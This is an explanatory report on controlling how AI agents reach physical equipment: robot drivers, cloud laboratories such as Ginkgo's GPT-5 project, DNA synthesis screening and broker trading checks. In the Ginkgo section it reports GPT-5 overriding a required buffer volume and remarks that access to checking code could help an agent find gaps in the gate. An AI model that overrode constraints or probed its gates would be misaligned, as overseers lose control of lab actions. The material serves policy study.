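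Open-sourcing will let outsiders inspect the safety code and find mistakes in it. It will also let anyone make a version of a driver without the limits, and Anthropic won't be able to withdraw that version. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that MHS works with any language model, including open-source ones, so Anthropic can't rely on Claude's training to make up for the missing limits. The developers of MHS want it to work with any model so that scientists don't depend on one vendor. Any protection MHS offers therefore has to come from the drivers, the machines, and the people who run them.

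### How many machines are there to command?

About 4.66 million industrial robots were in use worldwide in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *World Robotics 2025*, the annual count by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. Companies installed 542,000 industrial robots that year. The robots counted are mostly arms that weld, lift or assemble in factories, and the count excludes laboratory instruments.

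Humanoid robots are few by comparison. The market research firms Omdia and IDC put 2025 shipments at about 13,000 and nearly 18,000, respectively. A third firm, TrendForce, forecast more than 50,000 for 2026, which would still be under a tenth of the number of industrial robots installed in 2024.

No good figure exists for the share of these machines that a general AI model can command. A factory arm typically repeats a fixed program and takes new instructions only through its maker's controller, often on a network closed to the outside. The share that a model could command through MHS was close to zero at the end of August, because only the preview's participants had it.

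That share could grow much faster than the number of robots, because a driver is software. The world's stock of industrial robots rises by about a tenth each year, and each new robot has to be built, bought and installed. When a manufacturer releases a driver for arms it has already sold, all of those arms become easier to reach at once. Universal Robots plans to add MHS support to its robotics platform, and Doosan Robotics is testing it with its arms. Hugging Face is adding it to LeRobot, its robotics library, and Raspberry Pi is adding it to several of its small computers, which hobbyists use to run homemade devices. Forlini reports that Anthropic is also working with manufacturers on new products with MHS preinstalled.

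A model that can connect to a machine may still use it badly. Shivam points out that a common driver doesn't make a robot more dexterous, give a model a better understanding of friction and weight, or close the gap between how objects behave in simulation and in reality. The foam at Genentech is a small example of the same weakness. This weakness limits humanoids more than laboratory instruments, since a plate reader needs no dexterity and a pipetting robot repeats the same few movements.

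Forecasts for humanoid robots assume that these problems will be solved. Barclays expects the market to grow from $2–3 billion to about $40 billion in 2035, or as much as $200 billion if adoption goes well. Morgan Stanley expects more than a billion humanoids by 2050. That would require the number in use to grow by about 50% a year from tens of thousands in 2026.

Cars and phones show that a useful machine can spread that widely, but nobody knows yet how useful a humanoid will be. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but no comparable store of recordings captures how hands move and how much force they apply. Developers have to collect that data with real robots or people, or generate it in simulations that only partly match reality. Cost is another obstacle. Morgan Stanley put the price of a humanoid in rich countries at about $200,000 in 2024 and assumed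 it would fall to about $50,000 by 2050. Both banks also have a financial interest in the subject, since they earn money from clients who invest in robot makers and from companies that raise capital. Their forecasts are reasonable evidence that a large market is possible, but not a reliable guide to when it will arrive.

For gating, the near-term numbers to watch are therefore how many existing machines get a driver that a general agent can use, and how many of those drivers block any commands at all. A billion humanoid robots would matter a great deal if they came, but laboratories and factories are already deciding how to connect the equipment they own.

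### What European law will require

Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the European Union's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. TNW reports that it is the first EU machinery law to cover AI-based safety functions and machines with "self-evolving behaviour". A safety function protects people from injury, for example by stopping a robot arm when somebody steps into its path.

Under the regulation, manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves and declare that it complies. But makers of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. If such a system is built into a larger machine, the outside assessment covers only that system, and the usual rules apply to the rest.

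The regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour stay within its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct it at all times. Where software makes safety decisions, the machine must record data about them and keep it available for a year. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. This last rule comes close to addressing the question that MHS leaves open, because a limit that anyone could edit without leaving a record would probably not meet it.

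TNW argues that a file limiting an arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so whoever writes it may have written a regulated safety component. The text of the law supports only part of this journalist's reading. Its definition of a safety component includes software that is intended for a safety function and put on the market separately. But compulsory outside assessment depends on machine learning, which a fixed speed cap doesn't use. A company selling such a file could therefore be responsible for a safety component and still be allowed to assess it itself. If it sold a model that adjusted the cap as it learned, a notified body would have to assess the model.

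A laboratory that writes a driver for its own robot arm isn't selling a component, but it may still take on a manufacturer's duties if it changes the machine in a way the original maker didn't plan for. The change must also create or increase a hazard enough to require significant new protective measures. The regulation counts digital changes as well as physical ones, so connecting an old arm to an AI agent could qualify. The regulation exempts machinery designed specially for research and used temporarily in a laboratory, which would cover some experimental rigs but not an ordinary commercial robot arm used in one.

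## GPT-5 running experiments in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

With MHS, each laboratory runs its own drivers and decides what they block. In a cloud laboratory, one operator owns the instruments, which carry out experiments that customers send over the internet. Customers never touch the equipment, so every experiment must pass through the operator's software. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, one of OpenAI's language models, had spent six months designing experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston.

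### Six rounds of experiments

The goal was to make protein more cheaply. Biologists usually make a protein by putting its DNA into living cells and growing them. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break the cells open, extract the protein-making machinery, and mix this extract with the DNA and other ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids. The method is quick, but the extract and the DNA are expensive, and it is hard to predict how the ingredients will affect one another. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, had GPT-5 look for the mixture with the lowest cost per gram of protein. They used one test protein, which glows green, so a machine can measure how much a mixture has produced by its brightness.

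GPT-5 designed the experiments one plate at a time. A plate is a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells, and each one held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each, plus reference samples. GPT-5 wrote the design as a structured file. A program checked the file, and Ginkgo's software turned it into instructions for the instruments, each on its own cart with a robot arm. The machines dispensed the liquids, usually kept the plate at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. The results went back to GPT-5, which interpreted them in a kind of laboratory notebook and designed the next plates.

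OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. According to the preprint by Smith and colleagues, those totals cover the whole project, and the six rounds included 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The cheapest mixture made protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, which a separate group had published in 2025. The new mixture also produced 27% more protein per litre.

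It is hard to say how much of the 40% is due to GPT-5. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 a web browser, a computer, data analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Ginkgo's staff had also just changed the DNA design and improved how they prepared the cell extract. Smith and colleagues attribute the improvement to all these changes together.

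The $422 figure also comes from tubes that people filled by hand. The team retested its best mixtures this way because reactions in tubes get more oxygen and produce more protein, and because the previous record came from tubes. In the robots' plates, the same mixture produced about a tenth as much protein per litre. The $698 comes from the other group's published figures, and Ginkgo did not run the two mixtures side by side.

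It is also unclear how well the result carries over to other proteins. The team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve others. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a second test detected nine.

### What people still did

Ginkgo's staff did a good deal more than prepare, load and unload materials, which Smith and colleagues describe as most of the human work. According to their own account of the methods, staff wrote every protocol that the instruments followed, so GPT-5 chose only which ingredients went into each well and how much of each. Staff also grew the bacteria, made the cell extract from them and produced the reference protein. When GPT-5 wrote in its notebook that copies of the same mixture were giving very different results, staff reformulated some of the ingredients and tested by hand whether the machines could dispense them accurately.

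GPT-5 also suggested so many new ingredients that the team asked it to rank them. Staff then bought the ones they could find for sale and added them to the list GPT-5 could choose from. They left out most of the enzymes it suggested because nobody sold them.

In each of these jobs, a person could also have stopped something. GPT-5 could request an ingredient but couldn't obtain it, and it couldn't switch to a different kind of experiment unless somebody wrote a protocol for it. But the staff did these jobs to make the experiment work, and a company trying to speed up its laboratory will want to automate as many of them as it can.

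Writing protocols may be among the easier jobs to hand over to AI. Smith and colleagues say they chose not to have GPT-5 write them so that it would concentrate on the biology instead of debugging instructions for robots. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier agent had already learned a cloud laboratory's scripting language from the documentation and carried out chemical reactions from start to finish.

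### What the design check tested

The team built its check with Pydantic, a free software library that verifies the format of data. The rules covered the plate layout, the reference samples, the number of copies of each mixture, which ingredients were in stock and how much of each a well could receive. Some designs failed the check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as were needed.

The team found serious design errors in two of the 480 plates that the machines ran. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the required volume of a buffer solution to make room for other ingredients, which overfilled the wells. The team added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well received only glucose and ribose. That plate could not have produced any protein, but it passed because its layout was correct and the machines could run it.

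This was a good gate for its purpose. It ran before anything moved and rejected any ingredient that wasn't on the list, the permission-based design that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. From the fourth round on, GPT-5 had access to the checking code. That access is harmless if the rules cover everything that matters, but it would help an agent find any gaps.

The rules only covered whether an experiment could run. OpenAI describes the check as making sure that designs were "physically executable", and none of the rules that Smith and colleagues describe concerns what the protein does, who wants it or why. This project didn't need such rules, because people had already chosen a harmless protein and supplied its DNA, and the customer was a business partner. A cloud laboratory that takes orders from strangers would need information that isn't in the plate design to settle what a protein does,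 who wants it and why.

Even scientific merit was hard to check automatically. In the first three rounds, a second language model acting as a senior scientist scored the designs, and the team used the scores to choose which to run. Some of the best mixtures came from low-scoring designs.

### Keeping a self-driving laboratory within safe limits

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a fuller set of checks for self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans the experiments and machines carry them out. It starts from the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", its term for the fact that a correctly written command can still cause a fire or a collision. It cites tests in which current AI models made serious mistakes about laboratory safety, and concludes that the system around the model has to provide the protection.

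The owner first defines the conditions in which the laboratory may operate, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. Each condition is an inequality, c(x) ≤ 0, where x is the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, the positions of robot arms and which chemicals are present. The laboratory is within its limits when every condition holds.

A controller then keeps the laboratory inside those limits while it runs. It uses a "control barrier function" h(x), which is positive when conditions are safe and falls to zero at the limit. In the simplest version, the controller requires that h never fall faster than γh, where γ is a constant the designer picks. Suppose h is how many degrees a reactor is below its maximum temperature, and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 20 degrees below the maximum, the reactor may warm by up to 2 degrees a minute. At 5 degrees below, it may warm by only half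 a degree a minute, so it can approach the maximum without passing it.

If the AI's command would break this rule, the controller replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't. For example, it might reduce a heater's power instead of switching it off. This helps when refusing an action would be unsafe, because the process continues under control.

The framework treats each operation like a database transaction. The system records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, and checks the simulated result against the limits before it lets the machines start. It monitors them as they work and confirms the result at the end. If any stage fails, the system stops the operation and keeps a record.

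The guarantee depends on accurate equations for how the laboratory responds to commands, just as a formal gate depends on its world model. Accurate equations are realistic for a heater or a robot arm but much harder to get for a chemical reaction that nobody has tried. Like the limits in MHS drivers, these limits can prevent accidents, such as two chemicals mixing and exploding, but do little to stop an experiment with a harmful purpose.

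### How many cloud laboratories there are

RAND, a US research institute, identified 15 organisations worldwide with cloud laboratories in its April 2025 survey, *Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors*. Most appear to be private companies with platforms for their own use. In early 2026 only a handful sold remote experiments to outside scientists, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo, all in the United States. Strateos was by then moving towards installing its software at clients' sites.

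The totals vary partly because people define "cloud laboratory" differently. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) found no generally accepted definition. They trace the first cloud laboratories to the United States and the United Kingdom, followed by China, Canada and Singapore. Their examples include firms that mainly sell automation equipment or software to other laboratories. What matters for gating is how many places will run an experiment for a stranger, and the smaller count is closer to that number.

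These services are also expensive and hard to use. Emerald's contracts reportedly start at more than $250,000 a year. Each company has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff usually have to help new customers adapt their protocols to the machines. This effort is worthwhile for thousands of similar reactions, as in the GPT-5 project, but seldom for a one-off experiment. Brockmann and colleagues add that users still need laboratory experience to plan an experiment and foresee how it might fail, and that the machines can't yet perform some techniques.

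This makes the operator a promising place for a gate. It receives the whole protocol, knows which materials it will use, and can find out who the customer is. If it refuses, the customer has no other way to use those machines. A few companies could also agree on common rules fairly quickly. Because the operator is a separate business from the customer, it has its own reputation to protect and less reason to overlook something suspicious.

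Checks by cloud laboratory operators block only one route to dangerous biology, and at present probably not the most important one. A customer turned away by every cloud laboratory could still approach a contract research organisation, which does much the same work with human staff, or use an ordinary laboratory. Brockmann and colleagues think that cloud laboratories could help with developing and testing weapons, but that production on a military scale would almost certainly attract attention.

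### What could increase the number

A bill in the US Congress would add public cloud laboratories. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to study biotechnology and national security, summarizes the bill in *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act (Cloud LAB Act)*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, would plan a national network within a year, then create at least two new laboratories within two years and at least three more within four. Supporters want wider access to good equipment and large amounts of biological data for training AI models.

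Five laboratories would be a big increase on a handful, but they wouldn't necessarily be harder to gate, because they would belong to one network under one agency, which could make funding conditional on the same checks at each. NSCEB says the plan for the network would cover access, intellectual property and cybersecurity, but its summary doesn't mention screening customers or experiments. The NSF already has a separate programme to link remotely accessible laboratories through shared data and AI standards, so decisions about who can use such a network may come up even if the bill doesn't pass.

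Dangerous actions are harder to gate at private companies that automate their own laboratories. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars to build robotic laboratories, and that Periodic Labs raised $300 million for automated research on materials. When a company like this runs its own experiments on its own machines, it is both the customer and the operator, so it would be checking its own protocols and nobody outside would have to approve them. The same is true of a drug company that installs a cloud laboratory's software on its own premises.

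Smaller laboratories can automate too. A pipetting robot costs around $16,000, and free software lets a coding agent control it. MHS could make such machines much easier to connect to one another. The owner still needs to know enough biology to design an experiment and enough about the hardware to fix it, so these machines won't soon replace a cloud laboratory for someone without training. But each one gives AI a route to physical effects that doesn't go through any operator, and these machines could spread much faster than commercial cloud laboratories.

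### Checking customers and whole protocols

The first proposed control is customer screening. Brockmann and colleagues say that new users generally have to provide personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information. They doubt that such limited screening would stop a determined person who can hide their identity and intentions. A proper check would verify the customer's identity and affiliation, as a bank does before opening an account, and consider whether the work makes sense for that customer. Even that could fail if the affiliation is real, for example if a covert government programme places its orders through a genuine university.

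Operators could also form an industry consortium, so that customers can't simply move to a company with weaker checks. The model is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which companies that make DNA to order formed in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards. This model is imperfect because a voluntary body can't bind companies that don't join. *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* describes the consortium's founding as part of an appeal for legal requirements.

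Another proposal is to review the whole protocol, since steps that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a proof of concept that one person built at a hackathon. The software reads protocols in several formats, including Emerald's, and converts each into a graph of how its steps connect. It then applies rules that the laboratory can adjust, including rules on biosafety, hazardous waste and shipping.

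A customer could evade whole-protocol review by dividing the work between operators, just as someone could evade one bank's payment limit by using several banks. Operators could share records through a consortium, but drug companies pay for confidentiality and would probably resist. Such a review would also be hard to make into a formal gate, because deciding whether an experiment is suspicious takes scientific judgement and some knowledge of the customer. For now, part of that judgement comes from the staff who help new clients set up their experiments, and it could be lost if operators fully automate sign-up.

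Very little of this is compulsory. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that screening between digital design and physical execution "remains largely voluntary". They present customer checks and the consortium as proposals, and their roadmap lists screening as a goal for the next year. OpenAI says it assesses and reduces biological risks from its models under its Preparedness Framework, but this is the company's own policy and doesn't govern what a cloud laboratory accepts from users of other models.

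Export controls are the main exception. The European Union and other members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, require licences to export listed items. These controls can cover samples that a customer ships to a foreign cloud laboratory, products sent back, and some technical data. Authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect it is for a weapons programme.

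These laws cover transfers rather than experiments, so a customer who uses a cloud laboratory in the same country may never trigger them. They also exempt basic scientific research, and Brockmann and colleagues think this exemption could cover most of the data that cloud laboratories produce. New companies often don't know what the rules require, so the researchers want governments to contact operators directly and publish guidance.

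AI agents also complicate the customer check. A laboratory can verify the person or company that holds an account, but an agent may be using that account to submit experiments, perhaps with little supervision. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want each agent to have an identity that laboratories at different institutions can recognise, along with a record of what it did and on whose behalf. Their roadmap schedules this for its second year.

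## DNA synthesis screening as production spreads

GPT-5 could look for a cheaper way to make a protein in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory only because people had supplied the DNA for that protein. Biologists often order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. Many of these companies check the sequence and the customer before making the DNA. Biosecurity specialists often cite these checks as the most workable chokepoint between a dangerous design on a computer and a dangerous organism. But the checks have never covered every company, and benchtop machines now let laboratories make DNA themselves.

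### What a company checks

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his own industry screens DNA orders. A company compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. A match alone isn't enough to refuse an order, because a vaccine developer may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

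Comparing an order with a list is the only part of screening that resembles a formal gate, because a program can apply the list exactly. Somebody still has to judge whether a customer's explanation is believable. Screening also costs money, delays some orders and occasionally loses a sale.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) trace the idea of screening DNA orders to 2006, when a US government biosecurity advisory board recommended focusing on the step where customers order synthetic DNA from companies. Scientists had by then rebuilt the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from synthetic DNA. Also in 2006, a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that hadn't vetted the order properly.

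A sequence can come from a database, a scientist or an AI model. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that synthesis is the step that turns it into a molecule that can multiply in a living system. Specialised facilities used to do most of this work, so a check there could cover designs from any source without anyone inspecting the software that produced them.

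Synthesis is a strict chokepoint for some harms but not others. A genome unlike anything in nature has to be synthesised. But in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper by 王方 (2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that many ways of altering DNA don't require making it from scratch. Where those methods are enough, screening by synthesis companies is one control point among several. An attacker would also need more than DNA. Chan and colleagues found no published case of an AI-designed new human pathogen that worked in laboratory tests, and conclude that practical laboratory skill is still a substantial barrier.

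### How many companies screen

Companies that screen appear to sell most of the world's synthetic DNA, but they are a small minority of providers. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose common protocol requires screening, represented a majority of the global market in 2024, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. That share, under 10%, is probably an underestimate, since some of the others may screen without publicising it.

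The market share of companies that screen orders indicates how much ordinary trade is checked. The number of companies is a closer measure of coverage, because each company that sells without screening is a separate way to get DNA unchecked.

These companies operate in many countries. China has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Neither China nor India has a national screening policy, but Mehta and Hopkins note that large Chinese companies such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the consortium and attest that they screen. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that maps providers, interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by the companies they used.

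Gammack calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system" and says that a company that skips screening may win the orders that others delay or refuse. Companies that do screen therefore have a commercial reason to want a law requiring it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also want a law, and were among those who signed a June 2026 open letter asking Congress to act, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

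### The new American policy

In 2024 no country required screening by law. The US government instead used research funding, through a 2024 framework that told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed its rules. The framework relied on companies to confirm their own compliance and let them choose any screening software. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the check covered each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic sequence.

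President Trump withdrew the executive order behind the framework and in May 2025 ordered a stronger replacement, which was late. Companies had until 13 October 2026 to start judging sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

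The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the executive order's deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, summarises its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and pass every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and run test attacks on screeners and suppliers.

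Screeners will also report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. This makes a refusal more useful, because a customer whom one company turns away can no longer try another without anyone knowing. Institutions have a strong incentive to comply, since one researcher's violation can cost a whole university federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both customers the policy covers and customers it doesn't may screen everyone, but it doesn't have to. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will screen everyone, according to 王方. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, which gives American rules considerable influence over foreign suppliers. But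 Mehta and Hopkins list pharmaceutical companies among the main buyers, and many of those companies' purchases don't depend on federal grants.

It is also uncertain whether the policy will be carried out. NIST's duties under it depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is assured, although he calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. A future president could also revise the policy without Congress.

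### The bills in Congress

A law could cover private buyers. The leading proposal is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools.

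According to BillTrack50, the bill counts companies that make and distribute synthesis equipment as providers, so manufacturers of benchtop machines couldn't avoid the duty by selling a device instead of DNA. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* adds that providers would undergo audits and could face civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations.

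The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, and by mid-November neither this bill nor a House counterpart, H.R. 10197, had become law. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the text. California's legislature has considered its own screening bill, but Gammack argues that companies would find differing state rules hard to administer and that customers could easily order from elsewhere.

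### Europe, the United Kingdom and New Zealand

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, from December 2025, goes further than the American policy. It would require screening by every business that sells or makes synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) in the European Union, whoever the customer is. Benchtop machines would also have to include screening functions. Member states would audit providers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins, writing in about March 2026, expected the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

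The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024 that covers sequences, customers and benchtop equipment. In June 2026 Zakaria and colleagues still described compliance with it as voluntary. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, including for benchtop equipment, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The international standard ISO 20688-2 has set out how to screen orders since 2024, but no country has to adopt it.

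### When the machine is in the user's laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA from a sequence that its user enters. A laboratory that has one can make DNA without ordering it from a company, which bypasses the company's screening. Each machine without its own screening is therefore a separate route to physical effects.

Screening can be built into the synthesizer. Under the new American policy, a benchtop machine must not start a job until a verified screener has compared the sequence with NIST's list and authorised the job. A thousand of these machines might send all their jobs through a handful of screeners. Mehta and Hopkins say that nearly all the companies that supply screening to DNA providers and machine makers are American. Production could therefore spread to many laboratories while control stays in a few places, perhaps fewer than when each company screened its own orders.

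Screening built into a DNA synthesizer is a small version of the verified checks that Tegmark and Omohundro want inside dangerous devices. To meet Anderson's conditions, it must run for every job, and the machine's owner must not be able to remove it. Tampering is harder to prevent than with mail-order DNA, because the owner has physical access to the machine for years, while a mail-order customer has no access to the company's computers. Jobs run without an internet connection are harder still to screen, because the machine can't check them against an up-to-date list. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

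Up-to-date lists and software matter because researchers keep finding faults in screening. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science* that reported a flaw in the screening software suppliers use. Screening companies shipped fixes before the study was published. A few suppliers can install a fix quickly, but across thousands of synthesis machines, it would take effect quickly only if screening ran on the screener's servers or the machines updated themselves.

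The customer check is harder to move from the mail-order company to the machine than the sequence check. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes US health department guidance recommending that manufacturers verify that the people who buy their machines are legitimate. But a manufacturer may deal with a buyer only once, while a mail-order company can reconsider a customer with every order. Three years later, the person using the machine may be a student, a visitor or its second owner, or an AI agent may be sending it jobs. A screener could ask each user to log in, which would restore some of the information a mail-order company has about its customers.

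The new policy applies only to new machines. According to 王方, it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. Gronvall worries about misuse of the many machines already in laboratories.

Some parts of production can stay centralised even when synthesis spreads to many laboratories. Each laboratory still has to buy a machine and a continuing supply of the chemicals used to build DNA. If a machine accepts only its manufacturer's cartridges, then throughout the machine's life the manufacturer could refuse to supply it if its screening check stopped working. This control would be much weaker if the machine ran on chemicals that many companies sell.

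Length can also limit which DNA laboratories make themselves. Some benchtop machines make oligonucleotides, which are strands shorter than a gene, so a laboratory that wants a whole gene may still find it easier to order one. This protection is shrinking. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) that recent technical advances have made screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own. They are working on checks for shorter sequences and on securing the machines that make them.

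Market forecasts are of little help in judging how fast production will move to users' benches. Zakaria and colleagues cite a projection that the DNA synthesis market will grow from $5.95 billion in 2026 to $24.06 billion in 2034, about 19% a year, but this covers all DNA synthesis, wherever it happens. If the same large companies sold four times as much, the growth would add no new control points.

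### Screening as a matter of degree

Zakaria and colleagues, who work at RAND, IBBIS and the screening organisation SecureDNA, argue that companies' screening practices fall along a range, and object to dividing companies into those that screen and those that don't. A company with basic screening compares orders with a recognised list, confirms that the customer has a real institution and delivery address, keeps records, and names somebody to handle suspicious orders. More advanced companies consider what a sequence does, verify licences for sensitive orders and take part in shared tests.

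This matters for policy because governments may make the advanced practices a condition of entry. A small provider in a country without screening rules might then not screen at all, even though it could have managed the basic steps. The researchers would rather get many more companies to do some screening and raise the standard later. They see screening as one of several layers, including export controls and oversight within institutions, that each catch some of what the others miss.

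They also argue that gaps in the adoption of screening grow over time. Companies that start early gain trained staff, better data and familiarity with the rules, and the expected standard rises to match, so companies that start later have more to catch up on. Providers that don't screen can also charge less and deliver faster, which draws business away from those that do. Countries also define dangerous sequences differently, so a provider without its own biosecurity expert may not know which rules to follow.

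The mechanism is plausible, and the commercial part of it matches Gammack's account from inside the industry. But 69 of 700 is a count at one moment, so it can't show whether the gap between companies is widening, and some factors work to narrow it. BGI screens even though China doesn't require it, and IBBIS offers an open-source screening tool, so providers don't have to build their own.

Partial adoption is also a problem for this argument. If protection depends on the least careful provider, as the researchers say, improving most of the others achieves less than the number improved would imply. The same problem affects Monrad and colleagues' goal for 2030, that more than 80% of companies providing synthetic DNA or benchtop devices screen both orders and customers. With 700 providers, that could still leave almost 140 that don't.

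One proposal is to keep it unclear which companies don't screen orders. Someone who had to guess would probably have their first order screened, and might not get another chance if the company reported the attempt. This is a sensible way to get more protection while screening is incomplete, but it makes companies harder to hold publicly accountable. Zakaria and colleagues suggest measuring progress partly by whether companies mention screening in their documents, which would also show customers which companies don't. Confidential audits could let regulators measure progress without publishing a list of companies that don't screen.

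### Can the check follow production?

On a pessimistic reading, synthesis screening is weakening as a safeguard before it is fully in place. Under a tenth of known providers visibly screen, and the strongest American rule is almost a year from full effect and omits private buyers. Monrad and colleagues, who campaign for screening, concede that it could become less robust than they had hoped. They also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, although their own 2030 goal depends on it. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026), writing from Africa in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, similarly conclude that screening is still essential but no longer enough as the only safeguard.

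Screening may keep up as production spreads, because a check can go wherever DNA is made. Requiring a synthesis machine to get a screener's approval before each job is technically much simpler than gating an AI agent with a web browser, because the machine does one kind of thing and its instructions are strings of letters. The American policy and the EU proposal both take this approach, but neither has yet been shown to work across thousands of machines in other people's laboratories.

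The hopeful reading is right about what is possible, but the pessimistic one describes the present more accurately. Which one will describe the 2030s depends heavily on how soon screening starts, especially for machines. When a mail-order company starts screening, it checks every order from then on. A machine built without screening may go on making DNA for years, and anyone enforcing a later law would have to find it and either alter it or persuade its owner to give it up.

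## Payments and trading by software

The US policy on DNA screening doesn't cover private buyers, who can still order from a supplier that doesn't screen. A similar rule for share trading was far harder to avoid, because an order can't reach a US stock exchange without a broker. Payments by AI agents are developing through several channels at once, some of which go through a business that can refuse a payment, while others have almost nobody who can.

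### A gate at the broker

US stock exchanges take orders from member firms, mostly brokers, and each order carries a code identifying the firm responsible for it. By 2010 many brokers let hedge funds and other clients send orders electronically under the broker's code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) thought this was dangerous and adopted the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that some clients' orders passed through the broker's own systems, while others went straight to the exchange. Some brokers applied no checks to the direct orders, an arrangement called "naked" access, and might not know what their clients were trading. Others relied on a client's assurance that it had its own checks.

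Automated trading had greatly increased this risk. The SEC noted that an algorithm could place more than 1,000 orders a second. At 1,000 a second, a faulty algorithm that kept ordering 300 shares at $20 each would place 120,000 orders, worth $720 million in total, if people took two minutes to notice.

The rule requires the broker to check each order before it reaches the market. The checks must stop orders that would take the client or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders that look like mistakes, and orders for securities that the client isn't allowed to trade. The broker must control the checks directly and exclusively, although it can assign some of them to a client that is itself a registered broker. It must also review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies. The SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*,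 says the rule would effectively eliminate naked access.

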